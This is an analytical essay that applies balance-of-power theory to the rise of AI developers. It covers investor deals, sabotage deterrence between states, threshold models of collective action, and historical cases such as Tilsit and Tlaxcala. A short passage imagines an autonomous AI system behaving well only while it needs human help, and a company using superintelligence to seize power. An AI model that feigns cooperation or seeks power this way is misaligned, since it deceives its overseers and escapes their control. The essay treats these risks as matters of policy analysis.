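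A leader often rewards its followers only after they have helped, so they have to guess whether the reward will come. Suppose the leader offers a follower a reward r, measured as a share of the most the follower could hope for, and the follower thinks the leader will keep its word with probability q. The follower's expected payoff from joining is s = q × r, which it can compare with what it expects to get by resisting. If r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, then s = 0.4. If r = 0.5 and q = 0.9, then s = 0.45, so a smaller offer can be worth more to the follower when it trusts the leader more.

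The formula assumes that a follower gets nothing if the leader breaks its promise, but the result can be worse. Italy changed sides in the First World War to gain land from Austria but received what Schweller calls "a loser's share". The Soviet Union made a pact with Hitler, who then invaded it.

A self-interested leader keeps rewarding a follower only while the follower's help is worth more to the leader than what it gives up to provide the reward. Suppose the leader gives up 10 a year and gets help worth 15, so it provides the reward. If the value of the help will fall to 4 after three years, the leader will want to stop then. A follower that foresees this should count on only three years of rewards, even if the leader has promised twenty.

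Napoleon's treatment of Russia and Prussia at Tilsit in 1807 is a good example. He had just defeated both, but he still wanted Russia's help against Britain, so he offered the tsar a frontier on the Vistula and control of Finland. He already occupied Prussia and didn't need its consent. When the tsar spoke up for Prussia, Napoleon refused to admit it to the alliance and took a third of its territory. He later attacked his allies too, and Schweller thinks the coalition that finally defeated him would never have formed if he hadn't. Followers can punish a broken promise this way only if they still have armies.

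An AI developer could stop needing its partners much faster than Napoleon did. It now relies on other companies for chips, data centres and access to customers. If its AI systems learned to design the chips, run the data centres and find the customers, the developer would have less reason to keep those companies happy. Contract law would still protect them, a protection Prussia lacked. But Segal warns that a company with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, might be able to seize power, and no court could then make it pay its debts. An AI system acting on its own would be an even riskier partner. It might offer a very large r, but it would behave well while it needed help, whether or not it meant to keep its word.

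A promise is safer for the follower if the leader delivers part of it in advance. If the leader hands over half of the 0.8 at the start, the follower has 0.4 for certain and expects another 0.2 from the rest, which raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.6. The follower can also hold a hostage, something the leader values that the follower can keep or destroy if the leader cheats. Medieval rulers handed over their sons, and companies can put down a deposit or lodge their source code with a third party. Mutual dependence has a similar effect, but only while both sides need each other.

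### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Governments make deals for access to AI, as the United Arab Emirates did with the Stargate UAE data-centre project, but companies have disclosed more about their deals. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. Google invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's November listing and roughly $10 billion more in the accompanying private sale. At the listing price, Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% stake about $147 billion. Lichtenberg estimates their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion.

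Anthropic, in turn, must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". In the first nine months of 2026, it made about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, whose operators, including Amazon and Google, keep a fee and can see its prices. Anthropic has therefore given up much of its freedom to buy less computing or to keep its business terms from competitors.

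Amazon and Google accepted shares in Anthropic that they can sell but can't use to remove a director. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting shares, which mostly belong to "strategic business partners". A company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and an independent trust chooses most of the board.

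Several of the terms deal with the promise problem. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. These conditions protect the investors from paying too early. Broadcom accepted the opposite risk by agreeing to take up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying.

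The terms that Lichtenberg and Rijo describe give neither Amazon nor Google a right to inspect a model for danger or delay its release. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, so the hidden text could contain such a right. Both investors also have leverage through their data centres. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers might put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. But this leverage is commercial, and a shareholder with $150 billion at stake would hesitate to use it over a safety concern.

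This is an unusual form of bandwagoning. Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic's growth and accept a subordinate role in running it, but they also rent it computing power and compete with it. Their stakes may affect oversight mainly through the two companies' incentives. Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments in nine months, mostly from Anthropic, so a regulator that held back Claude would also hurt Amazon. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

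Investors in this position have a reason to lobby alongside the developer, but a shared interest isn't evidence that they are coordinating. For instance, the trade associations that supported Anthropic in court had their own members to protect from the Pentagon.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Quartz (2026). When OpenAI became a for-profit business in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. By OpenAI's account, Microsoft also kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In exchange, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft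 gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud work.

The AGI condition was a clear case of the promise problem. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights around the time OpenAI's technology became most valuable and OpenAI least needed a partner. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that Microsoft did secure access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

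Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI came under strain in February 2026, when Amazon committed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies over a related cloud agreement that it believed infringed its exclusive rights. OpenAI's head of revenue told staff that the original partnership had limited its ability to reach business customers.

They settled on new terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Reaching AGI would no longer end these payments. So Microsoft gave up a possibly larger reward for one it could count on. To use invented numbers,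 if r fell from 0.8 to 0.6 while q rose from 0.5 to 0.8, Microsoft's joining payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.48.

Microsoft had some power to object, since it could credibly threaten to sue. But the reported dispute was about who could sell OpenAI's models, and a lawsuit over exclusive rights would not have made those models safer. Even as OpenAI's largest partner, Microsoft could not stop OpenAI from taking Amazon's money.

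### Keeping an alternative

A company is in a stronger position if it can do without the leader. Microsoft partly has an alternative in Anthropic. It sells Claude to its cloud customers, owns shares in Anthropic, and together with Amazon and Google holds $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts (Rijo, 2026). If OpenAI offered worse terms, Microsoft could steer some of its customers to Claude. But it would then depend more on Anthropic, where it has no more say than Amazon does.

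Google went further and built its own models, Gemini, which compete with Claude for many of the same business customers. Google could lose access to Claude and still have frontier AI to use and sell. Amazon also has its own models, called Nova. A follower that uses its early rewards to become independent has less to fear from a broken promise. Schweller quotes a historian who made a similar point about Stalin, whose gains from the pact with Hitler also gave him strength to resist if Hitler turned on him.

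A company that is independent enough to refuse may still lack a reason to. Google signed when the Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" in 2026, even though it had its own models, large revenues from other customers and the example of Anthropic's refusal.

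## How the size and speed of a lead change the choice

A company as independent as Google can accept a powerful customer's terms now and still refuse them next year. But if a leader keeps growing, it may reach a point where refusal no longer works. Political scientists have tried to work out where that point lies for states, and how other states behave before and after a rising power reaches it.

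### The security curve

Realists disagree about whether growing power provokes resistance or discourages it. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that both sides are right, but about different stages of a state's rise. He plots a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, against its power relative to everyone else's. The curve rises, then falls, then rises again.

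Support for a growing state rises at first because weak states make poor allies, so its partners welcome the extra strength. Its rivals may dislike the growth, but organising a coalition against it is still more trouble than the danger justifies, so the state attracts more help than opposition.

Once a leading state's partners have all the protection they need, further growth in its power mostly gives it more control over them, and some of them leave. Their departure encourages its enemies, and neutral states start to worry about what will happen to them if one side wins outright. Fiammenghi uses the term "security threshold" for the point where extra power begins to make a state less safe. Germany was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887, when Bismarck's agreements protected it, but it was less safe because France, Russia and Britain were turning against it.

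The curve starts rising again at the absolute security threshold, the level of relative power beyond which no coalition can defeat the leader. Resisting then makes no sense, and rivals can only join the leader. Fiammenghi thinks Macedonia and Rome both became this strong relative to the Greek city-states.

Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about one-third of the military capabilities in the system, and the absolute threshold at about 45%. He takes the one-third figure from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of Europe's land powers and treats it as a first approximation. In principle the absolute threshold should be 50%, since at that level all the other states together are no stronger than the leader, but he sets it lower because coalitions waste some of their strength on holding together. He also warns against raising a threshold whenever states fail to balance and lowering it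 whenever they do, because that would make the theory impossible to refute.

Many scholars test theories of balancing by counting how many states resisted and how many joined. Fiammenghi objects that states differ too much in size for this to work. Many small states sided with Napoleon, but Denmark and Saxony affected France's security far less than Austria, Britain and Russia did. Similarly, fifty town councils that sign up with an AI developer may matter less than one regulator that can take the developer's model off the market.

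The curve has no time axis, so it is the same for a leader that grows over a century as for one that grows over a year. But Fiammenghi notes that a leader may rise too fast for others to organise effective opposition. His account of the United States after the Cold War is close to this. The Soviet Union had roughly matched American power for decades, and its unexpected collapse opened a gap so wide that other states had little choice but to accept it. He thought the United States had passed the absolute threshold by 2011. A leading AI company's advantage could grow just as suddenly, without any breakthrough of its own, if its closest competitor went bankrupt or lost its supply of chips.

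A leader can also try to get through the dangerous middle of the curve without provoking resistance. It can hide its ambitions, as Hitler did before the Second World War, appeal to a shared ideology, or share the benefits of its power. The United States paid for western Europe's recovery after 1945, and Fiammenghi thinks a more aggressive policy would probably have provoked European opposition.

A leader that shares benefits gives up a lot, and it has to share more as it grows more threatening. Once it passes the absolute threshold, it can cut what it shares, because nobody can punish it. Rivals who foresee this have reason to turn on the leader while they still can, in which case sharing will have gained it nothing. An ambitious leader may therefore decide to share nothing and rush for the threshold instead.

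### Ten institutions and one leader

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the size of the lead, its speed and the leader's offer interact. Ten institutions, each of strength 1, face a leader of strength L. If k of them resist, they win with probability k/(k + L). Each resister gets 1 if the group wins and 0 if it loses. An institution that joins the leader gets the joining payoff, s = 0.4, whatever happens to the others.

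An institution that resists alone wins with probability 1/(1 + L), which is more than the 0.4 the leader offers when L is below 1.5. Against a leader this weak, resisting is best for each institution no matter what the others do. If all ten resist, they win with probability 10/(10 + L), which falls to 0.4 when L reaches 15. Above 15, even a complete coalition offers its members less than the leader does, so everyone joins the leader.

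Between 1.5 and 15, both "all resist" and "all join" are stable, because nobody wants to leave a coalition of ten or be the only one resisting.

| Leader's strength (L) | Chance of winning if all ten resist | Chance of winning if one resists alone | Resisters needed before resisting beats joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 71% | 20% | 3 |
| 8 | 56% | 11% | 6 |
| 14 | 42% | 7% | 10 |
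| 20 | 33% | 5% | More than ten |

The last column shows what happens as the leader grows stronger. At a strength of 4, resistance is worthwhile if three institutions are determined to resist, whatever the other seven do. At 14, it is worthwhile only if all ten resist. If the ten could merge into one institution of strength 10, it would resist a leader of strength up to 15, because it would not have to guess what others would do.

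A better offer lowers the upper limit. With s = 0.6, it falls from 15 to about 6.7. Suppose the leader's strength is 7. If all ten resisted, they would have a 59% chance of winning, but each prefers a payoff of 0.6, so they all join a leader they would probably have beaten.

In this model, everyone joins once the leader's share of the total strength exceeds 1 − s, which is 60% when s is 0.4 and 40% when s is 0.6. Fiammenghi's figure of 45% would correspond to an s of 0.55. So the point of no return depends on the leader's strength, what it offers, and whether others believe the offer. If the leader promises a share of 0.8 and the institutions see a 75% chance that it keeps its promise, s is 0.6. If they realise that a leader past the threshold has no reason to keep its word, and lower that chance to 25%, s drops to 0.2 and the upper limit rises to 40. They would then be right to resist a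 much stronger leader, although at a strength of 40 they would have only a 20% chance of winning.

The growth from 1.5 to 15 is tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings. If the leader's strength doubles once a year relative to the others, the institutions have 3.3 years in which a coalition is both necessary and worthwhile. If it doubles every quarter, they have ten months. A tax office that needs two years to retrain its staff and move its records to another supplier would have enough time in the slow case, but not in the fast one. Institutions can also gain time by growing. If the leader doubles every year and the institutions double every two years, the 3.3 years become 6.6.

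Among other things, the model leaves out the possibility that joiners make the leader stronger. An AI developer gets money and data from its customers, and a state gets soldiers from its allies. If each joiner added 1 to the leader's strength, a lone resister would face the leader and nine joiners, so it would do better to join even if the leader was very weak on its own. The upper limit would stay at 15, since nobody has joined when all ten resist. But "all join" would be stable from the beginning, so a weak leader could win simply because everyone expected it to.

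### Balancing outside modern Europe

Most theories of balancing come from modern Europe, where no state dominated the others for long. To test whether this was typical, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight case studies from other times and places. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours from about 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

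If states generally balance, most of these systems should have stayed divided among several powers. Instead, one state repeatedly came to dominate. To test the theory more fairly, Kaufman and colleagues also asked whether states had tried to balance but been overwhelmed. They counted an action as balancing only if it was meant to check the state that might dominate the whole system. Under this rule, a king who allied with Assyria against a local enemy was bandwagoning, even if the local enemy frightened him more.

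The rule is strict, and Walt would have classified some of these kings differently. But it suits a study of whether anyone stops a rising leader, since an alliance against somebody else doesn't help stop that leader. It also applies to AI policy. If the United States is the state most likely to dominate through AI, a government that adopts American models brings that outcome closer, even if its only motive is fear of China.

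One factor that Kaufman and colleagues examine is how well a state can turn its gains into further strength, which affects how fast its lead grows. Some empires spent more on holding conquered land than they got out of it. Others administered their land better and used what they took to conquer more. An AI developer would be like the second group if its models helped it build better models faster than its rivals could copy them.

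New powers can also restore a balance. In modern Europe, states at the edge of the system, most notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly came in to do this. New AI developers might do the same, but they would have to become strong enough before the leader was too far ahead to catch.

Coalitions also failed for reasons other than speed. States often couldn't tell which rival was the main danger, and weakening an old empire sometimes let a new one rise. Ambitious rulers could also pay some opponents to stay out of the fight.

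These results count against the idea that balancing is a law of international politics. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), whose author also reviewed four books on the balance of power for *World Politics*, similarly concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the combined evidence. A weaker version might survive, in which states arm and form alliances against a leader but do not necessarily succeed.

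It is harder to say how far the Assyrian case applies to AI. Unlike the premodern systems, today's has important international organisations and nuclear weapons, which let a weaker state threaten a much stronger one. Both might make resistance easier now. But the cases do show that we can't rely on a balance to form by itself.

### Leaders that want markets

Europe may also be a poor guide because its would-be conquerors had large armies close to the states they threatened. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions within Europe over five centuries with coalitions against the world's leading sea power. Great powers often united against the strongest state within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. They formed more and larger alliances with the sea power than against it, and as its lead grew, the coalitions against it became fewer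 and smaller.

Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than they want the territory of other great powers. A sea power becomes a threat when it takes particular actions, whereas a state with a huge army threatens its neighbours just by existing.

Fiammenghi doubts that we can learn much from the naval evidence. He points out that Levy and Thompson count Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers, although neither came close to dominating anyone, so other states unsurprisingly left them alone. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the low overall rate of balancing, but it does less to explain why stronger sea powers met even less opposition than weaker ones. If the early leaders were too weak to bother with, opposition should have increased as later leaders became stronger.

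An AI company looks a lot like a sea power in that it wants customers, gains little by ruining them, and usually offers them something they need. If the comparison holds, we should expect most institutions to side with a leading AI company, to do so more readily as it grows, and to object mainly when it does something specific, like raising prices or cutting off a customer. The tax office in the earlier example behaved roughly this way.

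The comparison with nineteenth-century Britain is better evidence of what institutions will do than of whether they will be safe. Britain's neighbours could see that its army was too small to conquer Europe, so they could trade with it, get its help against one another and still govern themselves. An AI company has no such obvious limit. Its product works inside the customer's offices, reading files and drafting decisions, so selling to a ministry can gradually give the company a kind of influence over the ministry that Britain's navy never had over an inland capital.

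A company's interest in markets may also not last. New owners could want something else, or a government could take over its models, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Claude. Whether a state that leads in AI resembles a sea power or a land power depends on how it behaves. The United States resembles a sea power when it sells access to its models, and is more like a land power when it uses AI to build weapons. An AI system acting on its own might have no interest in markets.

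### The size of the leads in late 2026

Several developers have similar scores at the top of AI benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October 2026. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then another Google model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). A customer unhappy with one of these companies can find a model of similar quality at another.

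Benchmark scores show how well models do on a set of tests, not how powerful their developers are. Two companies with equal scores could differ enormously in computing capacity, money, influence over governments and the strength of their unreleased models. A close race among developers also doesn't necessarily help those who want to check them. A ministry can use the competition to get a lower price, but if every leading developer refuses independent audits, it can't get one by switching suppliers. When the Pentagon wanted AI without Anthropic's limits, competition helped it find suppliers that would accept its terms.

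The gap looks much wider between states, as the American share of the world's AI computing performance is far above Fiammenghi's 45%. But his thresholds refer to military capabilities, and nobody knows how much military power a given amount of computing produces. American companies also own much of this computing, and they don't act as a single group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival governments may disagree about who is ahead. Two of them could go to war, each believing it would win.

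They might also disagree about what a lead is worth. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or building a perfect missile defence. According to *Triple Risk*, the political scientist James Fearon replies that even superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. If Fearon is right, countries with nuclear weapons could remain hard to coerce long after falling behind in AI, though countries without them would have less protection.

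The speed of AI progress is just as uncertain. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's research, although it wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found faster change in one part of AI research, choosing experiments. The best models' efficiency at this had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best of 24 human experts. The three-month doubling matches the faster of the two speeds in the ten-institution example, but it doesn't show that power would grow that fast. Choosing experiments well is only one input to better AI, better AI is only one input to power, and rivals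 can use the same models.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. An institution that accepted these estimates would probably have more than a decade to build its own expertise, but would have a one-in-five chance of having hardly any time. Starting with the checks that take longest to build would be sensible, since they would be missing if the faster outcome came.

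### Sabotage before the threshold

If a leader can become too strong to resist, its rivals have a reason to act early. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states sabotage a rival's bid to dominate through AI, follows this logic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat alone to stop anyone from trying to get far ahead. Their strategy combines this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and staying competitive.

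Sabotage differs from an ordinary coalition because it weakens the leader instead of strengthening the resisters. One capable rival can do it without waiting for the other institutions to join. It would be most valuable when progress is fast. In the ten-institution example, a leader of strength 12 that doubles every year will reach the limit of 15 in about four months, and a six-month delay would extend this to ten. If it doubles every quarter, it will reach the limit in about one month, and the same delay would extend this to seven. But a rival would then have only that one month to notice the danger and decide to act.

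In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims, with China as the state that falls behind and the United States as the leader. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney thinks is about 70% likely. If so, China must be willing to launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States must then back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Although each claim is more likely than not, multiplying them gives only about a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage holds the leader back. The result is sensitive to these guesses, since raising all three to 80% would double it.

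China might decide not to attack because it expects to catch up by copying American advances or stealing the models. It might also fear retaliation, particularly if cyberattacks, which are already common, were not enough and it had to launch missile strikes on American soil. Even successful attacks might not stop the United States, which could spread its training runs over many sites or move them underground.

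Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible at all. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack. Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each side was safe because it could strike back after an attack, while this proposal depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

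The hardest problem for a rival may be knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a leader could expand its data centres so gradually that no single expansion seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never shot any down. A rival could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. Mazarr worries about the same vagueness, because two frightened governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could easily believe one had happened when it hadn't.

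The disagreement is partly about how suddenly AI will advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about a sudden bid for dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with larger gains in some fields than in others, so that no country gets an absolute advantage at a single moment. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development and, above all, make their societies harder to damage. His plan is better if progress is gradual. But if one country pulls ahead within months, a promise not to attack would protect it when others most needed to stop it.

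The two approaches also call for opposite preparations. A government that wanted sabotage to work would build its data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney notes that it might also choose weaker cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing. Criminals could exploit the same weaknesses. Mazarr would disperse the data centres and defend them as well as possible. Delaney and Mazarr both want better ways for each side to find out what the other is building. Delaney argues that without them, each side would be tempted to break any agreement to slow down before the other did.

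## Waiting to see what others do

An agreement to slow down AI fails if each side expects the other to break it, and resistance to a leader can fail in the same way. In the ten-institution example, all ten could join the leader even if they would be better off resisting together, because an institution that resists alone usually loses.

Suppose two regulators both want a developer to accept an independent audit. In one version, the developer can punish a regulator that makes the demand alone by withholding its next model from that regulator's country. In another, a single audit would protect both countries because the regulator publishes the results, but audits are expensive. The table gives invented figures for what each regulator gains.

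| | Both demand an audit | Only one demands it | Neither demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can punish a lone regulator | 3 each | 0 for the one that demands it, 2 for the other | 1 each |
| One audit protects both countries | 2 each | 2 for the one that demands it, 3 for the other | 0 each |

When the developer can punish a lone regulator, each regulator wants to do whatever the other does. With these figures, a regulator should demand the audit only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to demand it too. Two regulators that want an audit may go without one because each doubts that the other will demand it.

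When one audit protects both, each regulator would like the other to pay for it. This is buck-passing, and if both try it, nobody audits the developer. A regulator that publicly promises to act encourages its partner in the first situation, but here it gives its partner an excuse to do nothing.

### Passed bucks and chain gangs

Waltz thought that a world of several great powers was prone to two opposite mistakes. States might pass the buck, as they did before the Second World War, or tie themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless ally could drag them all into war, as in 1914. Scholars call the second mistake chain-ganging, because when one member of a chain gang stumbles off a cliff, the others follow.

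A government can't use a theory that predicts both mistakes to decide which one to worry about. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that which mistake is more likely depends on whether governments think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If conquest looks quick, an ally could fall before help arrives, so a state has to commit in advance and fight from the first day. If conquest looks slow, a state can let others do the early fighting and join when both sides are tired.

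Before 1914 most governments expected a short war. Germany planned to defeat France in a single offensive and then turn on Russia. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador in 1912 that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". Some Russian officers wanted to stand aside while Germany and France wore each other out, but others feared that France would collapse within weeks and leave Russia to face Germany alone. So Russia invaded East Prussia in August 1914 before its army was ready, and lost a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, at first committed only about four divisions.

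After four years of trench warfare, governments expected the next war to be slow. Stalin thought that France and Britain could hold off Germany for a long time without Soviet help, and the fall of France in 1940 astonished him. France had also waited, in its case for Britain. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat Czechoslovakia, leaving France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Germany's western fortifications had 517 bunkers at the time and 11,283 when France went to war a year later.

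Governments misjudged who had the advantage both times, since defenders had it in 1914 and attackers had it in 1940. But their stated beliefs were sometimes excuses. The French army chief, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be a bloodbath, but told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to leave the fighting to others partly shaped French estimates. That weakens their claim that beliefs about military advantage caused governments to act as they did, although they still think France really expected to hold out with British help.

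If the theory applies to AI, institutions will pass the buck when they expect a leader's power to grow slowly and somebody else to be able to contain it. For example, a small EU member state may leave supervising AI companies to Brussels. This might be one reason so few member states had named a contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though a staff shortage would have the same result.

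In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, other developers would benefit if the courts limited the government's power to punish suppliers, but Anthropic bore the burden of the fight. OpenAI criticised the designation and trade associations supported Anthropic in court, a much smaller sacrifice than refusing the Pentagon's terms would have been. Britain had a similar policy in the 1930s, called "limited liability".

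Chain-ganging is more likely if governments believe that a single AI breakthrough could decide everything. A country might then feel obliged to defend an ally's AI project whatever the consequences, even if the ally had provoked a rival into sabotaging it.

### Putting it off

Institutions can also leave the burden of resisting to their successors. Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) uses mathematical models to study three ways a threatened state can respond: moving its own resources into defence, bargaining with the state that threatens it, or looking for allies. Powell concluded that many common arguments about how states behave under threat do not hold up.

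In their 2017 book *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey credit Powell, among others, with the point that a state will balance only if it expects to lose less or achieve more by doing so now than later. Suppose a government would lose 10 units by resisting a leader today. It sees a 30% chance that the leader will prove dangerous, and it would then lose 30 by resisting later. The expected loss from waiting is 9, so it waits. If the leader is growing so fast that the government would lose 60 by resisting later, the expected loss from waiting is 18, and resisting now is better. But if the government thinks it would lose only 8, in independence, by joining the leader, it will join in both cases.

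These numbers are invented, but they show why fast growth alone may not provoke resistance. When growth is faster, a government loses more by waiting, and it can respond by joining.

Savic and Shirkey think that delay explains the 1930s better than buck-passing does. Britain and France were both rearming, and hoped to be stronger against Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. The two explanations are compatible, since France was waiting for both British troops and its own new weapons. Delay makes sense only for an institution that expects to gain on the leader in the meantime. France did not gain on Germany, as the German bunkers show, and an AI regulator that hires ten engineers a year may not gain ground either.

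Their model also suggests that uncertainty about a rival's strength does more harm than uncertainty about its intentions. A state that knows its rival's strength can work out how large a defence it would need if the rival proved hostile, but a state that knows only that its rival is hostile can't tell how much to prepare. This conflicts with the usual emphasis on intentions, including Walt's. It also gives regulators a reason to inspect what a developer's unreleased models can do, even if they trust the developer completely.

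### How checks disappear one at a time

Most leaders face many institutions, and these differ in how many others must act before they will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes such differences among people by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person does it too.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot could start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd is almost identical, but only the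 first person riots.

Granovetter finds the outcome for any crowd by counting the people whose thresholds are no higher than the number already rioting, and repeating the count until it stops changing. The formula is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less.

Suppose that 100 national regulators require independent audits of AI models, and each worries that developers will avoid its country if few others still require them. A new minister in one country scraps the audits for local reasons. With Granovetter's first set of thresholds, a second regulator follows, then a third, until even the regulator that would have kept its audits after 98 others dropped theirs gives them up. But if the second regulator would wait for two others to drop their audits instead of one, 99 countries keep theirs.

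Granovetter gets the same result for a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, is 12, about four people out of 100 join. If it is 13, everyone joins. A survey that reported only regulators' average support for audits would miss the difference between losing four audits and losing them all.

Inferring what institutions want from what they did is also risky. Eight technology companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms by May 2026, but they may not have been equally willing. OpenAI's agreement two months earlier could have made it easier for others to sign, or they might have signed anyway.

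Unlike the people in the square, real regulators can talk to one another and agree in advance to keep a check. A regulator can also restore an audit it has dropped, which the simplest version of the model doesn't allow, but restoring it takes longer if the auditors have found other jobs.

### Tlaxcala and the conquest of Mexico

In August 1519, Hernán Cortés marched inland from the Gulf coast with a few hundred Spaniards. The strongest power in the region was an alliance led by the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, usually called the Aztecs. Tlaxcala, a confederation east of Tenochtitlan, had kept its independence through decades of war. The Mexica and their allies had surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton.

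The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés. He arrived with men from towns that had been paying tribute to the Mexica, and he had exchanged gifts with the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, so he looked like a friend of their enemy. After several battles, they had suffered heavy losses and had failed to destroy his army. They made peace and then became his allies.

The Tlaxcalans had a chance to change their minds in the summer of 1520. The Mexica had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men, and the survivors, many of them wounded, had retreated to Tlaxcala. Mexica envoys proposed that Tlaxcala, their old enemy, unite with them against the Spaniards. Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had fought Cortés the year before, wanted to accept.

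Other Tlaxcalan lords refused. They had little reason to believe that the Mexica would leave them alone once the Spaniards were dead. Savic and Shirkey argue that all balancing happens because states can't make believable promises, since a state that could bind itself never to misuse its power could make a deal with its rivals. According to later Tlaxcalan testimony, Cortés promised Tlaxcala a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns such as Cholula, and permanent freedom from tribute.

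Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 after a siege in which tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other Indigenous allies fought beside at most about a thousand Spaniards. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged during the campaign for leaving the army. Tlaxcala received part of its reward. It kept its own Indigenous government under the Spanish Crown. The Crown assigned people in most of the region to private Spanish lords, but not the Tlaxcalans. But Spain needed Tlaxcala much less after the siege than during it. Tlaxcala didn't get the neighbouring towns, and the Crown soon demanded a yearly tribute in maize.

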